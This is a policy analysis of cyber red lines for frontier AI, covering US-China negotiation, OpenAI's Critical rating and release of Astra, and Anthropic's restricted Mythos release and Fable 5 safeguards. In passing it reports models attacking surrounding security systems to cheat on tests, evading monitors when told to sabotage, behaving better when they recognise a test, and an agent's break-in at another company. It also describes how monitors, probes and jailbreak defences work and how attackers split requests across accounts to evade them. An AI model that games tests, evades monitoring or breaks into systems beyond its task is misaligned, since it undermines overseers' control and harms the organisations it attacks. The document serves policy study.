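None of these bills could stop a laboratory in China. In September 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues urged President Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi Jinping on the development, testing and use of frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. If such an agreement included a cyber red line, the negotiators would have to choose whether to define it by harm or by technique.

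There is a good case for defining red lines by harm. The Wassenaar members, who were mostly allies, spent four years repairing a definition of intrusion software. A list of attack techniques also goes out of date, and negotiating one might require each side to reveal which techniques it knows. The Chinese and American governments already think in terms of consequences. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that China's cybersecurity standards body ranks AI security incidents partly by business losses and "social harm". The American bills measure harm in deaths and dollars.

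States also seem to respect at least one limit based on consequences. *Cyber red flags*, from the German think tank interface, proposes seven signs that a state's hacking has become irresponsible, including physical injuries, physical disruption and loss of operational control. A reply in Lawfare agrees that states have observed the threshold of physical harm. It questions whether the people who run cyber operations care about norms, but argues that governments care about political costs and retaliation.

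This precedent is weaker than it looks because it concerns attacks rather than models. After an attack, there is a victim, some evidence and perhaps a culprit to retaliate against. A red line for models has to work before there is a victim, so one government must persuade another to give up something valuable based on a forecast.

American evaluators might think a Chinese model has a 5 percent chance of causing a $10 billion loss within a year, while its developer thinks the chance is 0.1 percent. The expected harm is $500 million on the first estimate and $10 million on the second. If the year passes without such a loss, both sides can say they were right, because even the Americans thought that outcome was 95 percent likely. The results of a test attack on a replica network would be harder to dispute. But the developer would have to let foreigners examine its model, and if the model succeeded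 in the attack, the test would also show that it was useful to the military.

Military interest is probably the greater obstacle. The FRONTIER Act exempts "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and China could reasonably ask for the same exemption. The China Daily article *Beijing expresses concerns over US plan to partner with AI firms* (Zhao, 2026) relays media reports that the US Department of War was discussing automated reconnaissance of Chinese power facilities with AI companies, to prepare for cyberattacks in a conflict. A government with such plans wants a model that can navigate a power grid's systems, and a red line about blackouts would forbid the most useful ones.

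The Beijing statement's focus on autonomous attacks may help here, although it leaves out criminals who direct their own attacks. If the red line covered only models acting without human control, both militaries could keep operations that their officers supervise. Neither would benefit if its agent attacked a foreign power company and its government had to explain that nobody ordered the attack. But a model that can attack under supervision can usually attack without it, so a red line based on capability would still cover the models the militaries want. The two governments could more easily agree on how to run such models, for example by requiring secure test environments and a prompt warning to the other side if an agent escapes.

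## OpenAI: the High and Critical cyber levels and the Astra decision

The bills in Congress would let the government halt a dangerous model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its main safety policy, already instructs the company to halt any model whose hacking ability reaches a level called Critical. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model, Astra, had reached that level, and it released Astra to the public two days later.

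### The two levels

The framework covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. Each has a High level and a Critical level. In general, a High capability makes an existing risk significantly worse, while a Critical one could create a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". For cybersecurity, the levels are as follows:

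| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Removes bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Finds zero-days "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems and writes working exploits for them without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
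| The harm OpenAI fears | Many more attacks of existing kinds, which could upset the offense–defense balance | A catastrophe caused by a single actor, for example by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself |
| What OpenAI must do | Protect the model from theft, guard against misuse before outside release, and guard against unwanted behaviour by the model before large-scale internal use | Halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

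The second and third tiers of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework use much of the same wording.

### What "severe harm" is for

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. That dollar figure is at least 200 times the minimum in California's SB 53. The extortion group's $600 million is at most 0.3 percent of OpenAI's figure, and the $2 billion total for the many small attacks is at most 1 percent.

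The severe-harm figure matters less than it would in a law, because OpenAI mainly uses it to decide which capabilities to track and where to set the levels. Once a model has a listed capability, the company has to act, whether or not anyone can show that a disaster of that size is likely. OpenAI also considers severe harm when it judges whether its safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI tracks a kind of capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

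1. *Plausible.* OpenAI can identify a way for advanced AI to bring about severe harm.
2. *Measurable.* OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe.* At least one plausible scenario reaches the level of severe harm.
4. *Net new.* Without advanced AI, nobody could bring about the outcome with existing tools, such as those of 2021, at the same scale, at the same cost or with the same kind of attacker.
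5. *Instantaneous or irremediable.* People feel the harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

Hacking can count as "net new" even though criminals were already shutting down large companies in 2021, because the criterion also covers the scale of an attack, its cost and who carries it out. If an attack took a skilled team several months in 2021 and a beginner can now do it in an afternoon, the beginner's attack is net new.

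OpenAI uses the 2021 baseline only to choose which categories to track, and neither cyber level mentions a year. Rival models can, however, affect how strict OpenAI's safeguards must be. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own after concluding that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's, which requires little if that developer has none.

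### "Cyber operations" by attackers and defenders

OpenAI describes the cybersecurity category as a model's ability to help develop tools and carry out operations "for cyberdefense and cyberoffense". The High level refers to "cyber operations" without specifying which kind. A model therefore reaches High if it can automate either a security firm's break-in to a hospital's network with the hospital's permission or a gang's break-in to a power operator's network.

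The word "cyberattacks" in the Critical level's definition makes little difference, because a model that can take over a well-protected network without permission can also do so with permission.

The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the High level "sounds pretty vague" and that the Critical level sounds extremely high. It also argued that because High requires "automating", it could miss models that "massively boost humans" before they automate anything. The extortion group might get that kind of boost from weeks of good advice. The second objection is a little too strong, because the framework uses the word "including" to introduce automation as one way to remove bottlenecks. But both of the framework's examples involve automation, and a company that wanted to avoid a High rating could emphasize that to argue its model doesn't qualify.

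### Planning for High

In December 2025 OpenAI began planning as though every new model could reach the High cyber level, according to its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). The company's models had improved quickly at capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November.

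The announcement also described High differently from the framework, as the ability either to develop working zero-day exploits for use over a network against well-defended systems, or to "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. A model that only advises human attackers could qualify under the second criterion, which largely resolves the blog post's objection.

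The first part is harder to reconcile with the framework, which places zero-day exploits against well-protected systems at the Critical level. Presumably a High model can produce a few of these exploits with some human help, while a Critical one can produce them for many systems by itself. OpenAI didn't explain the difference, so an outsider reading both texts could disagree with the company about which level a model had reached.

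In February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. It later rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High too. That model took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI had not designated any model as Critical by then. An AI agent can therefore break into another company without reaching Critical, the level at which the framework requires a halt.

### "We cannot rule out"

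On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent.

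It made sense for OpenAI to act before it was sure the model was Critical. Under its framework, a single round of tests gives a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to get results from it. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have continued to train a possibly Critical model under weaker controls.

On August 18, OpenAI described further measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Some Astra training and testing met the new security rules and continued, but a significant number of Astra projects remained paused.

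In the new monitoring system, automatic detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any visible reasoning. If the system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

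OpenAI requires this monitoring during reinforcement learning and tool-using tests for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The rule uses an existing model as its threshold instead of the framework's High or Critical level. This makes it easier to apply, although staff still have to decide what "capable" means for a model that is better than Sol at some tasks and worse at others.

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

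OpenAI describes the evidence in its September 1 announcement, *Path to Astra* (2026), and in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports on the released model's tests and safeguards.

ExploitBench is a public test in which a model tries to write exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 100 percent, but OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated because Astra had probably seen information about old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled another published flaw and used it to take control.

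OpenAI therefore built a similar test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two zero-days that were not part of the test. This was better evidence, but most of the task still involved known flaws, while the Critical level is about unknown ones.

In the most relevant tests, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and told it to work out for itself how to break in. Astra could use up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results but weren't allowed to suggest ideas.

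Astra broke out of the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The finished exploit let an attacker run commands on a computer if its browser opened a malicious file. Astra needed no more than 12 hours to find a way for an ordinary user of the operating system to gain full control.

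In tests by Irregular, an outside security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

This evidence doesn't quite prove that Astra met the literal definition of Critical. The framework requires exploits of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's experts tested two well-protected products, and the operating system exploit works only for someone who can already run programs on the computer. The framework doesn't define "hardened", so OpenAI and Irregular may have used the word differently.

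On September 1, OpenAI paraphrased the Critical level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". The paraphrase omits the severity levels and the word "critical", and it replaces "without human intervention" with a condition that is easier to meet. The evidence fits the paraphrase better than the full definition, which OpenAI also quoted.

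OpenAI could probably have defended a rating of High. It deserves credit for choosing Critical, which carried more duties and gave critics a reason to demand a halt. Still, the choice shows how much these levels depend on the company's judgment. Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the advice of its internal Safety Advisory Group, though the board can reverse that decision.

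### Did OpenAI halt development?

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the framework had committed the company to pausing development at Critical, and that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. However, OpenAI later wrote that the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face break-in and was meant to make its training systems more secure. The finding about Astra led to narrower restrictions, which let work continue if it met the new rules.

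On August 28, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after its first warning.

In OpenAI's favor, the framework requires a halt only until the company has "specified" adequate safeguards. OpenAI announced new controls on the same day as the warning, so on this reading the halt could have been very short. OpenAI could also argue that the duty to halt began only with the formal designation on September 1, by which time the safeguards were ready.

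These arguments are too generous to the company. The framework describes security controls for High models in detail but contains no standard for Critical ones. OpenAI's August announcements listed measures it was taking but gave outsiders no standard for judging whether they were enough. Most readers would also take "halt further development" to mean stopping work on the model. OpenAI slowed down considerably, and at real expense, but it stopped only some of that work.

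OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but did not. Axios reported on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, and said most of it dated from 2023. On September 28, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". No revised version appears to have come out by early December, so the April 2025 levels still apply.

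The September document suggests how the rules may change. OpenAI wants to require structured safety documentation before it continues any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. Ideally this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about the risk, as used in other safety-critical industries. The requirement would apply to every such run, without anyone first having to decide whether the model had crossed a line in cybersecurity. Someone would still have to judge whether the argument was good enough.

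### How the tester gets access

The Critical level doesn't distinguish the authorized tester from the extortion group, so OpenAI has to do so by other means. It trains Astra to refuse requests that break OpenAI's rules, and separate software scans conversations and blocks harmful answers. Vetted users can get more help through an access program called Daybreak.

In August OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers, Blue and Red, and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for authorized vulnerability research, as TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported. Organizations apply for their teams, and individuals can request access by verifying their identity. Individual members must also turn on extra account security to use Daybreak Blue. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's more advanced cyber abilities and planned to widen access later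 through Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI found that Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit (code showing that an attacker could use a flaw) without Daybreak Blue, and 92 percent with it. For simulated attacks like those a penetration tester carries out, the figure rose from 7.4 to 76.9 percent. The hospital's testers therefore need Daybreak access to do much of their job with Astra. If they don't have it, the model will usually refuse them, as it does the gang.

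This is a workable way to separate the two, but checking who the testers are doesn't establish that the hospital has agreed to the test. A vetted user could lie about having the hospital's permission, or a criminal could take over the user's account. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that accounts can be stolen and that approved users can go beyond their approved scope. It also notes that someone can split an attack into harmless-looking steps across several accounts. Monitoring has to catch all of this, often by inferring a user's purpose from technical requests that honest testers make too.

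Criminals can also try to get past the refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model break its rules. On one set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The separate filters might have stopped the other 8.5 percent. Four outside companies that tested Astra with all its safeguards found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company says it added protections against them.

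### The disasters OpenAI planned for

To design the safeguards, OpenAI considered three scenarios:

- an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system;
- an attack that disrupts critical infrastructure, such as the computers that run industrial equipment;
- a large break-in at global financial institutions that costs billions of dollars.

For each scenario, it assessed whether Astra would reduce the skill, time, money or effort that attackers need. This is an uplift test, although neither cyber level in the framework mentions uplift. The scenarios also include disasters too small to meet the framework's definition of severe harm. A multibillion-dollar bank intrusion falls well short of the definition's threshold of hundreds of billions, and the extortion group's attack on the power operator fits the second scenario despite costing only $600 million.

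The safeguards are therefore more cautious than the framework's definition of harm requires. They still don't aim directly at the many small attacks that involve no single large event. The High level fits those attacks better because it concerns increases in the volume of existing attacks. Most criminals who want ordinary help would still run into the refusals, whatever scenario OpenAI designed them for.

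OpenAI also planned for the possibility that Astra would act on its own, with no criminal involved, as in the case of the unsupervised agent. It gave models the hardest tasks from the kind of test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, along with a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did.

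This is encouraging, but six days after release OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. For example, models may behave better when they realize they are in a test. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to sabotage a task. OpenAI had described a similar problem under the framework's High level in 2025, warning that a model able to bypass technical restrictions could weaken the company's ability to manage every other risk.

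### Legitimate work that the safeguards block

OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more "friction" at launch than it ultimately wants. It warned that they might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to computer security. When they interrupt a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but if a company has connected Astra to its own software, the task stops.

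In the system card, OpenAI calls action against whole accounts "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain" and admits that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work. Axios also reported, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that OpenAI had acknowledged the limits would prevent some legitimate work by government agencies and businesses.

These warnings are about what might happen and don't show how often the systems make such mistakes. The completion rates are a partial guide. An honest tester without Daybreak access would fail to get an exploit from Astra about 98 times in 100, but most of those failures probably result from OpenAI's policy of reserving this work for people it has vetted. Counting real mistakes would require checking which blocked users had permission for their work, which OpenAI often can't know.

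Even for vetted users in the Daybreak Blue tier, Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent of a separate set of advanced requests, some of which a professional tester might need. OpenAI considers this consistent with the tier's purpose.

### GPT-6 Cyber

On November 5, OpenAI announced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model trained to find exploitable flaws "while staying within the scope that researchers set". At first, only selected Daybreak Red customers could use it. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributed the restriction to concerns that, in the wrong hands, the model could greatly increase cyberattacks.

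OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical, up from High for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). The new model reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same research tools. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classified as high severity.

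Results like these are evidence of danger under the framework, but they are also why defenders want the model. The Firefox work resembles the patching program, because the fixes that Mozilla began making soon after OpenAI's reports could also help attackers. Neither cyber level reflects this trade-off, because both are based only on what the model can do. The framework covers defense separately, in an instruction for OpenAI to contribute to better defensive tools once a model is High.

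OpenAI has since offered defenders $1 billion in credits for using its models, according to its *Daybreak* page. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of OpenAI policy proposals, argues that there is now a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage. This is a good reason to let hospitals and software vendors use a Critical model before everyone else. But the length of the window depends on when attackers get an equally capable model, perhaps from a developer with no access rules.

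## Anthropic: the cyber operations wording and the restricted release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic made a release decision without a written cyber threshold five months before OpenAI compared Astra with one. In April 2026, it withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public, largely because of its hacking ability. It shared the model with selected organizations that could use it to secure important software. Anthropic's main safety policy had once described a dangerous level of "Cyber Operations", but the company removed that description from its thresholds in February 2026.

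### From "Cyber Operations" to compliance tiers

The cyber operations description in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) covers the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples are discovering "novel zero-day exploit chains" (exploits for several unknown flaws, each taking the attacker further into a system), developing complex malware, and running large, hard-to-detect break-ins.

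The Frontier Model Forum lists Anthropic's Cyber Operations wording as a capability threshold. In Anthropic's policy, however, a "Capability Threshold" was a level at which the company had to upgrade its safeguards, and it had set such levels only for weapons of mass destruction and AI research. The policy put Cyber Operations in a separate table of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards once Anthropic understood them better. The company promised to consult experts, test its models, document notable results, and consider releasing models with advanced hacking skills in stages or to limited groups. Because the tests could come after release and Anthropic had only to consider limiting access, it could have sold a model that matched the description to the general public.

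The first version of the policy was stricter in one respect. Anthropic (2023) set a general threshold for models that would substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company could release such a model only if world-class experts had tried and failed to get dangerous help from it in fields including cybersecurity. Anthropic measured the added risk against a baseline of search engines and textbooks, and excluded other companies' language models from that baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom".

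Anthropic once had a formal uplift threshold that carried fixed duties and could have applied to hacking, but the company had not yet worked out what a model would have to do in cybersecurity to cross it. The later wording was more specific about hacking but required much less of Anthropic.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, eleven days after the Forum published its table. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and AI that automates research, but not hacking. Anthropic doesn't mention hacking in its summaries of the three updates it made by the end of May. In version 3.0, "catastrophic risk" means the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. Anthropic uses separate documents to address the lower thresholds in laws such as SB 53.

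One of these is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published on December 19, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It sorts models into tiers for several risks, including "cyber offense", as Anthropic explained in its announcement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, describes two cyber tiers:

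- *Tier 1.* The model gives meaningful technical help with active operations that use known techniques, but it still needs human input to complete large ones.
- *Tier 2.* The model runs whole operations by itself, develops new offensive capabilities, and adapts in order to stay inside the systems it has entered.

As of June 2026, these tiers were Anthropic's only formal cyber thresholds. SB 53 obliges large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the tiers have a legal weight that the Cyber Operations wording never had. But Anthropic links the tiers to duties only loosely, writing that they "inform" which safeguards it has to develop before a broad release.

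### "Destructive" attacks and their examples

The word "destructive" helps separate attack from defense. A security firm that breaks into a hospital's network with permission takes care not to damage anything, so its test isn't a destructive attack, however skilled it is. The extortion group's attack on a power operator is destructive, at least if shutting down equipment counts as destroying it. The wording covers models that "enhance" attacks as well as those that automate them, so it applies even when humans are in charge.

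The word also leaves out some serious crimes that destroy nothing, such as when a gang quietly copies a bank's customer records, or when the unsupervised agent looks around another company's servers and leaves.

The examples remove most of the distinction, because penetration testers also look for zero-days, chain exploits together and hide their break-ins. Hard-to-detect break-ins are also more typical of spying than of destruction, since a company will usually notice that its disks have been wiped.

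Anthropic has to assess a model before anybody uses it. At that point it can check whether the model builds an exploit chain, but not whether future users will be destructive. If Anthropic had ever turned this wording into a real threshold, the examples would therefore probably have become the test, and "destructive" would have explained only why the company was worried. A stricter reading is possible, in which finding zero-days counts only as part of a destructive attack, but it would have been hard to apply before release.

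The many small attacks also fit the wording badly because most of them are not "sophisticated". But a model that let ten thousand beginners carry out sophisticated attacks would certainly qualify.

### The evidence about Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, the same day that version 3.0 of the policy took effect. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers with very little human guidance. Anthropic reasoned that these skills would help defenders but could also speed up attacks if everyone had them. It therefore offered the model, through a program called Project Glasswing, to organizations that maintain important software, under terms that restrict them to cybersecurity work.

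The most informative of the published tests used version 147 of Firefox. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found crashes in it, and Mozilla had fixed the underlying flaws in version 148. Anthropic gave each model 50 categories of these crashes and asked it to write an exploit that would run an attacker's commands. Opus 4.6 had managed this only twice in several hundred attempts in earlier work, while Mythos Preview did it very reliably.

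Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws, so Anthropic removed them and ran the test again. Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one. The test was easier than a real attack because it used Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox and other protections.

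Outside evaluators tested the model on replicas of company networks. It was the first model to complete one of their private exercises from start to finish, and it also completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. They concluded that it could attack at least a small, poorly defended company network by itself. The replicas lacked active defenders and many ordinary defensive tools.

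The model failed at a simulation of operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. This was the exercise closest to the extortion group's attack on a power operator. The model also found no new way to escape a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. These failures don't show that it couldn't do either, because its results were still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

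The blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Mythos* that a general release would have given attackers zero-day exploits for "essentially all the software on Earth". The tests don't support so broad a claim, since the model failed against some well-protected targets. But attackers could do serious harm with only a few reliable exploits for popular browsers.

Epoch AI (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the existing trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding them. The Firefox test fits this conclusion, because the older model had already found the crashes and Mythos Preview added the ability to turn them into exploits. The improvement was smaller on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws from a short description,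 where the score rose from 67 to 83 percent.

Defenders gain most from finding a flaw, because they can't fix it until someone has found it. An exploit mainly helps them show how urgent the fix is, but attackers need one. If the model's improvement was mostly in exploitation, the case for keeping it from the public was stronger than the case that Glasswing's partners would find many more flaws with it.

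### Policy or judgment?

Anthropic states in a footnote that its decision not to release Claude Mythos generally "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy's thresholds no longer covered hacking, so they could hardly have required the restriction.

The footnote caused an argument on the forum LessWrong, under the post *anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do i think*. On one reading, it was an admission that the policy had failed to control the release of a dangerous model. A commenter replied that Anthropic might only mean that the danger was specific, not the kind of runaway general intelligence that the policy is for. Both can be true, because the policy worked as designed but the design left out the main reason for withholding the model.

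The older wording wouldn't have required Anthropic to restrict the release either. Mythos Preview closely fits the first example under Cyber Operations, but that wording only required the company to "consider" limited access or a staged release. Glasswing is the sort of arrangement Anthropic had in mind in 2025, and the 2023 policy also allowed, but didn't require, the company to give vetted users a model that was too dangerous to release generally.

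The compliance framework probably didn't require the restriction. In June, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview but still put it in Tier 1, the lower tier.

That classification is open to dispute. Tier 1 refers to "known attack techniques", while these models find previously unknown flaws. Anthropic could answer that using familiar methods to look for an unknown flaw is a known technique, and that Tier 2 requires a model to complete the whole operation alone, including persistence. This is a fair reading, but it leaves a wide gap between technical help and complete autonomy, which includes models that write new exploits but need a human to run a large campaign. OpenAI later gave Astra its highest rating largely because of zero-day exploits. Astra may well have been more capable at hacking than Anthropic's models, but exploits alone might not have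 qualified it for Tier 2.

### How Fable 5 sorts requests

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small number of trusted partners, starting with those in Glasswing. The two differ in the safeguards around the model.

For hacking, these work in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which uses the probe's result in deciding whether to block the conversation. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Software developers who connect to Fable 5 directly get a refusal with a reason, unless they have chosen a fallback model.

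Anthropic had described the principle behind the sorting in April, when it divided suspicious uses of Mythos Preview into three categories:

1. *Prohibited use.* Honest uses are very rare. The example is developing computer worms, which spread by themselves.
2. *High-risk dual use.* Some uses are honest, but an attacker could do significant harm. The example is developing exploits.
3. *Dual use.* Honest uses are common, but there is some potential for harm. The example is detecting vulnerabilities.

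Glasswing's partners could do all of these, because Anthropic monitored their requests without blocking them. For models on general release, it planned to block the first category and most of the second.

This approach depends on how many of the people making a given request are likely to be honest and how much damage the others could do, whereas the Cyber Operations wording depends on whether an attack is destructive. Suppose that 95 of 100 people asking for an exploit are testers and five are criminals. Blocking all 100 is reasonable if each criminal would cause millions of dollars in damage, but not if each would only deface a website. Anthropic hasn't published such figures, and they would be hard to estimate, but these are the right factors to consider.

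SecurityBrief UK reported that Anthropic sorts cyber uses of Fable 5 into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. The prohibited group includes ransomware, "destructive sabotage" and stealing data, so it covers the quiet theft that the word "destructive" did not cover. The high-risk group explicitly includes penetration testing. Fable 5's safeguards therefore block the hospital's testers as well as the extortion group, even when the testers have permission. Anthropic directs people with legitimate dual-use work to Opus 4.8 and its Cyber Verification Program. Like OpenAI's Daybreak, the program separates attackers from defenders by vetting users, but vetted testers get a weaker model than Fable 5.

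The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts in ExploitBench, the public test of exploit-writing on Chrome's V8 engine. They did so after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300, though an attacker might still learn something useful in that time. Anthropic describes breaking the safeguards as "extremely difficult", but not impossible.

It also concludes that Fable 5 gives no uplift in hacking compared with Opus 4.8. That is almost guaranteed, since Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests. The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. In 2023 Anthropic excluded other advanced AI systems from the baseline, and its April assessment for biological and chemical weapons still compared models with the tools of 2023. Here Anthropic compares a new model with one of its own recent ones. Opus 4.8 can already reproduce 78 percent of the flaws in CyberGym, so "no uplift" means only that Fable 5 is no more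 helpful to hackers than a model that would have been alarming not long before.

The safeguards also hinder honest users. Anthropic admits that it put broad coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. The safeguards triggered consistently in its cyber tests, including CyberGym, where the model only has to reproduce known flaws. A programmer who wants to confirm an old bug may therefore get Opus 4.8 too.

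### Glasswing and the patching program

The vendor's model in the patching program may well match the first example in the Cyber Operations wording, since it finds zero-days and perhaps chains them together, even though the vendor has no destructive purpose. Anthropic had allowed for such defensive uses in 2025, when it wrote that they might eventually make stronger safeguards unnecessary.

Skill at exploitation also helps the vendor decide which of many crashes to deal with first. In an internal test based on OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches for bugs in open-source software, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 about 830 starting points in 228 projects. The model caused a memory-related crash in 80 percent of them. In 32 percent it could also write data where it shouldn't, which is a more serious risk. It took full control of the program's execution in only 13.

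Attackers can use the same skill to work out exploits from patches. ExploitBench comes very close to measuring this, because it gives the model a flawed version of V8 and the patch that repairs it, then asks for an exploit. Mythos 5 earned 78 percent of the points, Mythos Preview 69 percent and Opus 4.8 40 percent. Mythos 5 was able to run commands of its choice in more than half of the 41 cases. The Firefox test was similar, since Mozilla had already fixed the flaws.

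Criminals with a model like this could turn a published fix into an attack much faster than by hand. Restricting access makes that harder while the partners work through their software, which is a better reason for Glasswing than anything in the Cyber Operations wording.

Counts of flaws found and fixed can also be misleading. Suppose Glasswing's partners find 1,000 flaws and publish fixes for 900. Attackers can study those fixes immediately, so every customer who hasn't installed them is at greater risk than before. The 100 unfixed flaws may do no harm for years if nobody else knows about them. Whether the program has made people safer therefore depends on how quickly customers update and on which flaws criminals would have found anyway.

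### The case for judgment, and who can check it

Fixed tests go out of date quickly. Mythos Preview solved each of the 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a set of hacking competition puzzles, in all ten attempts. A threshold based on Cybench would have shown that the model had passed, but not by how much. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic says it found lists of required controls "overly rigid" and now prefers asking developers for a strong argument that their models are safe.

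Anthropic's judgment also led it to be more cautious than its safety policy required, twice in three months. No threshold in the policy required it to withhold Mythos Preview from general release, and it wrote that it had "chosen" to add safeguards to Fable 5 even though the underlying model was in the lower tier. In April, Anthropic clarified in the policy that it remains free to pause development even when the policy doesn't require it.

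But Anthropic is equally free not to restrict a release. If it releases the next Mythos to everyone, perhaps because a competitor has just done so with a similar model, outsiders may be unable to point to a broken rule. OpenAI's Critical level was vague, but it included a promise to halt development, so critics could see that the company had stopped only part of the work.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle and complains that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. For hacking, the broken promise was small, because the previous version had promised little more than testing and consultation. But the new policy also removed the unfinished hacking threshold that Anthropic could have completed.

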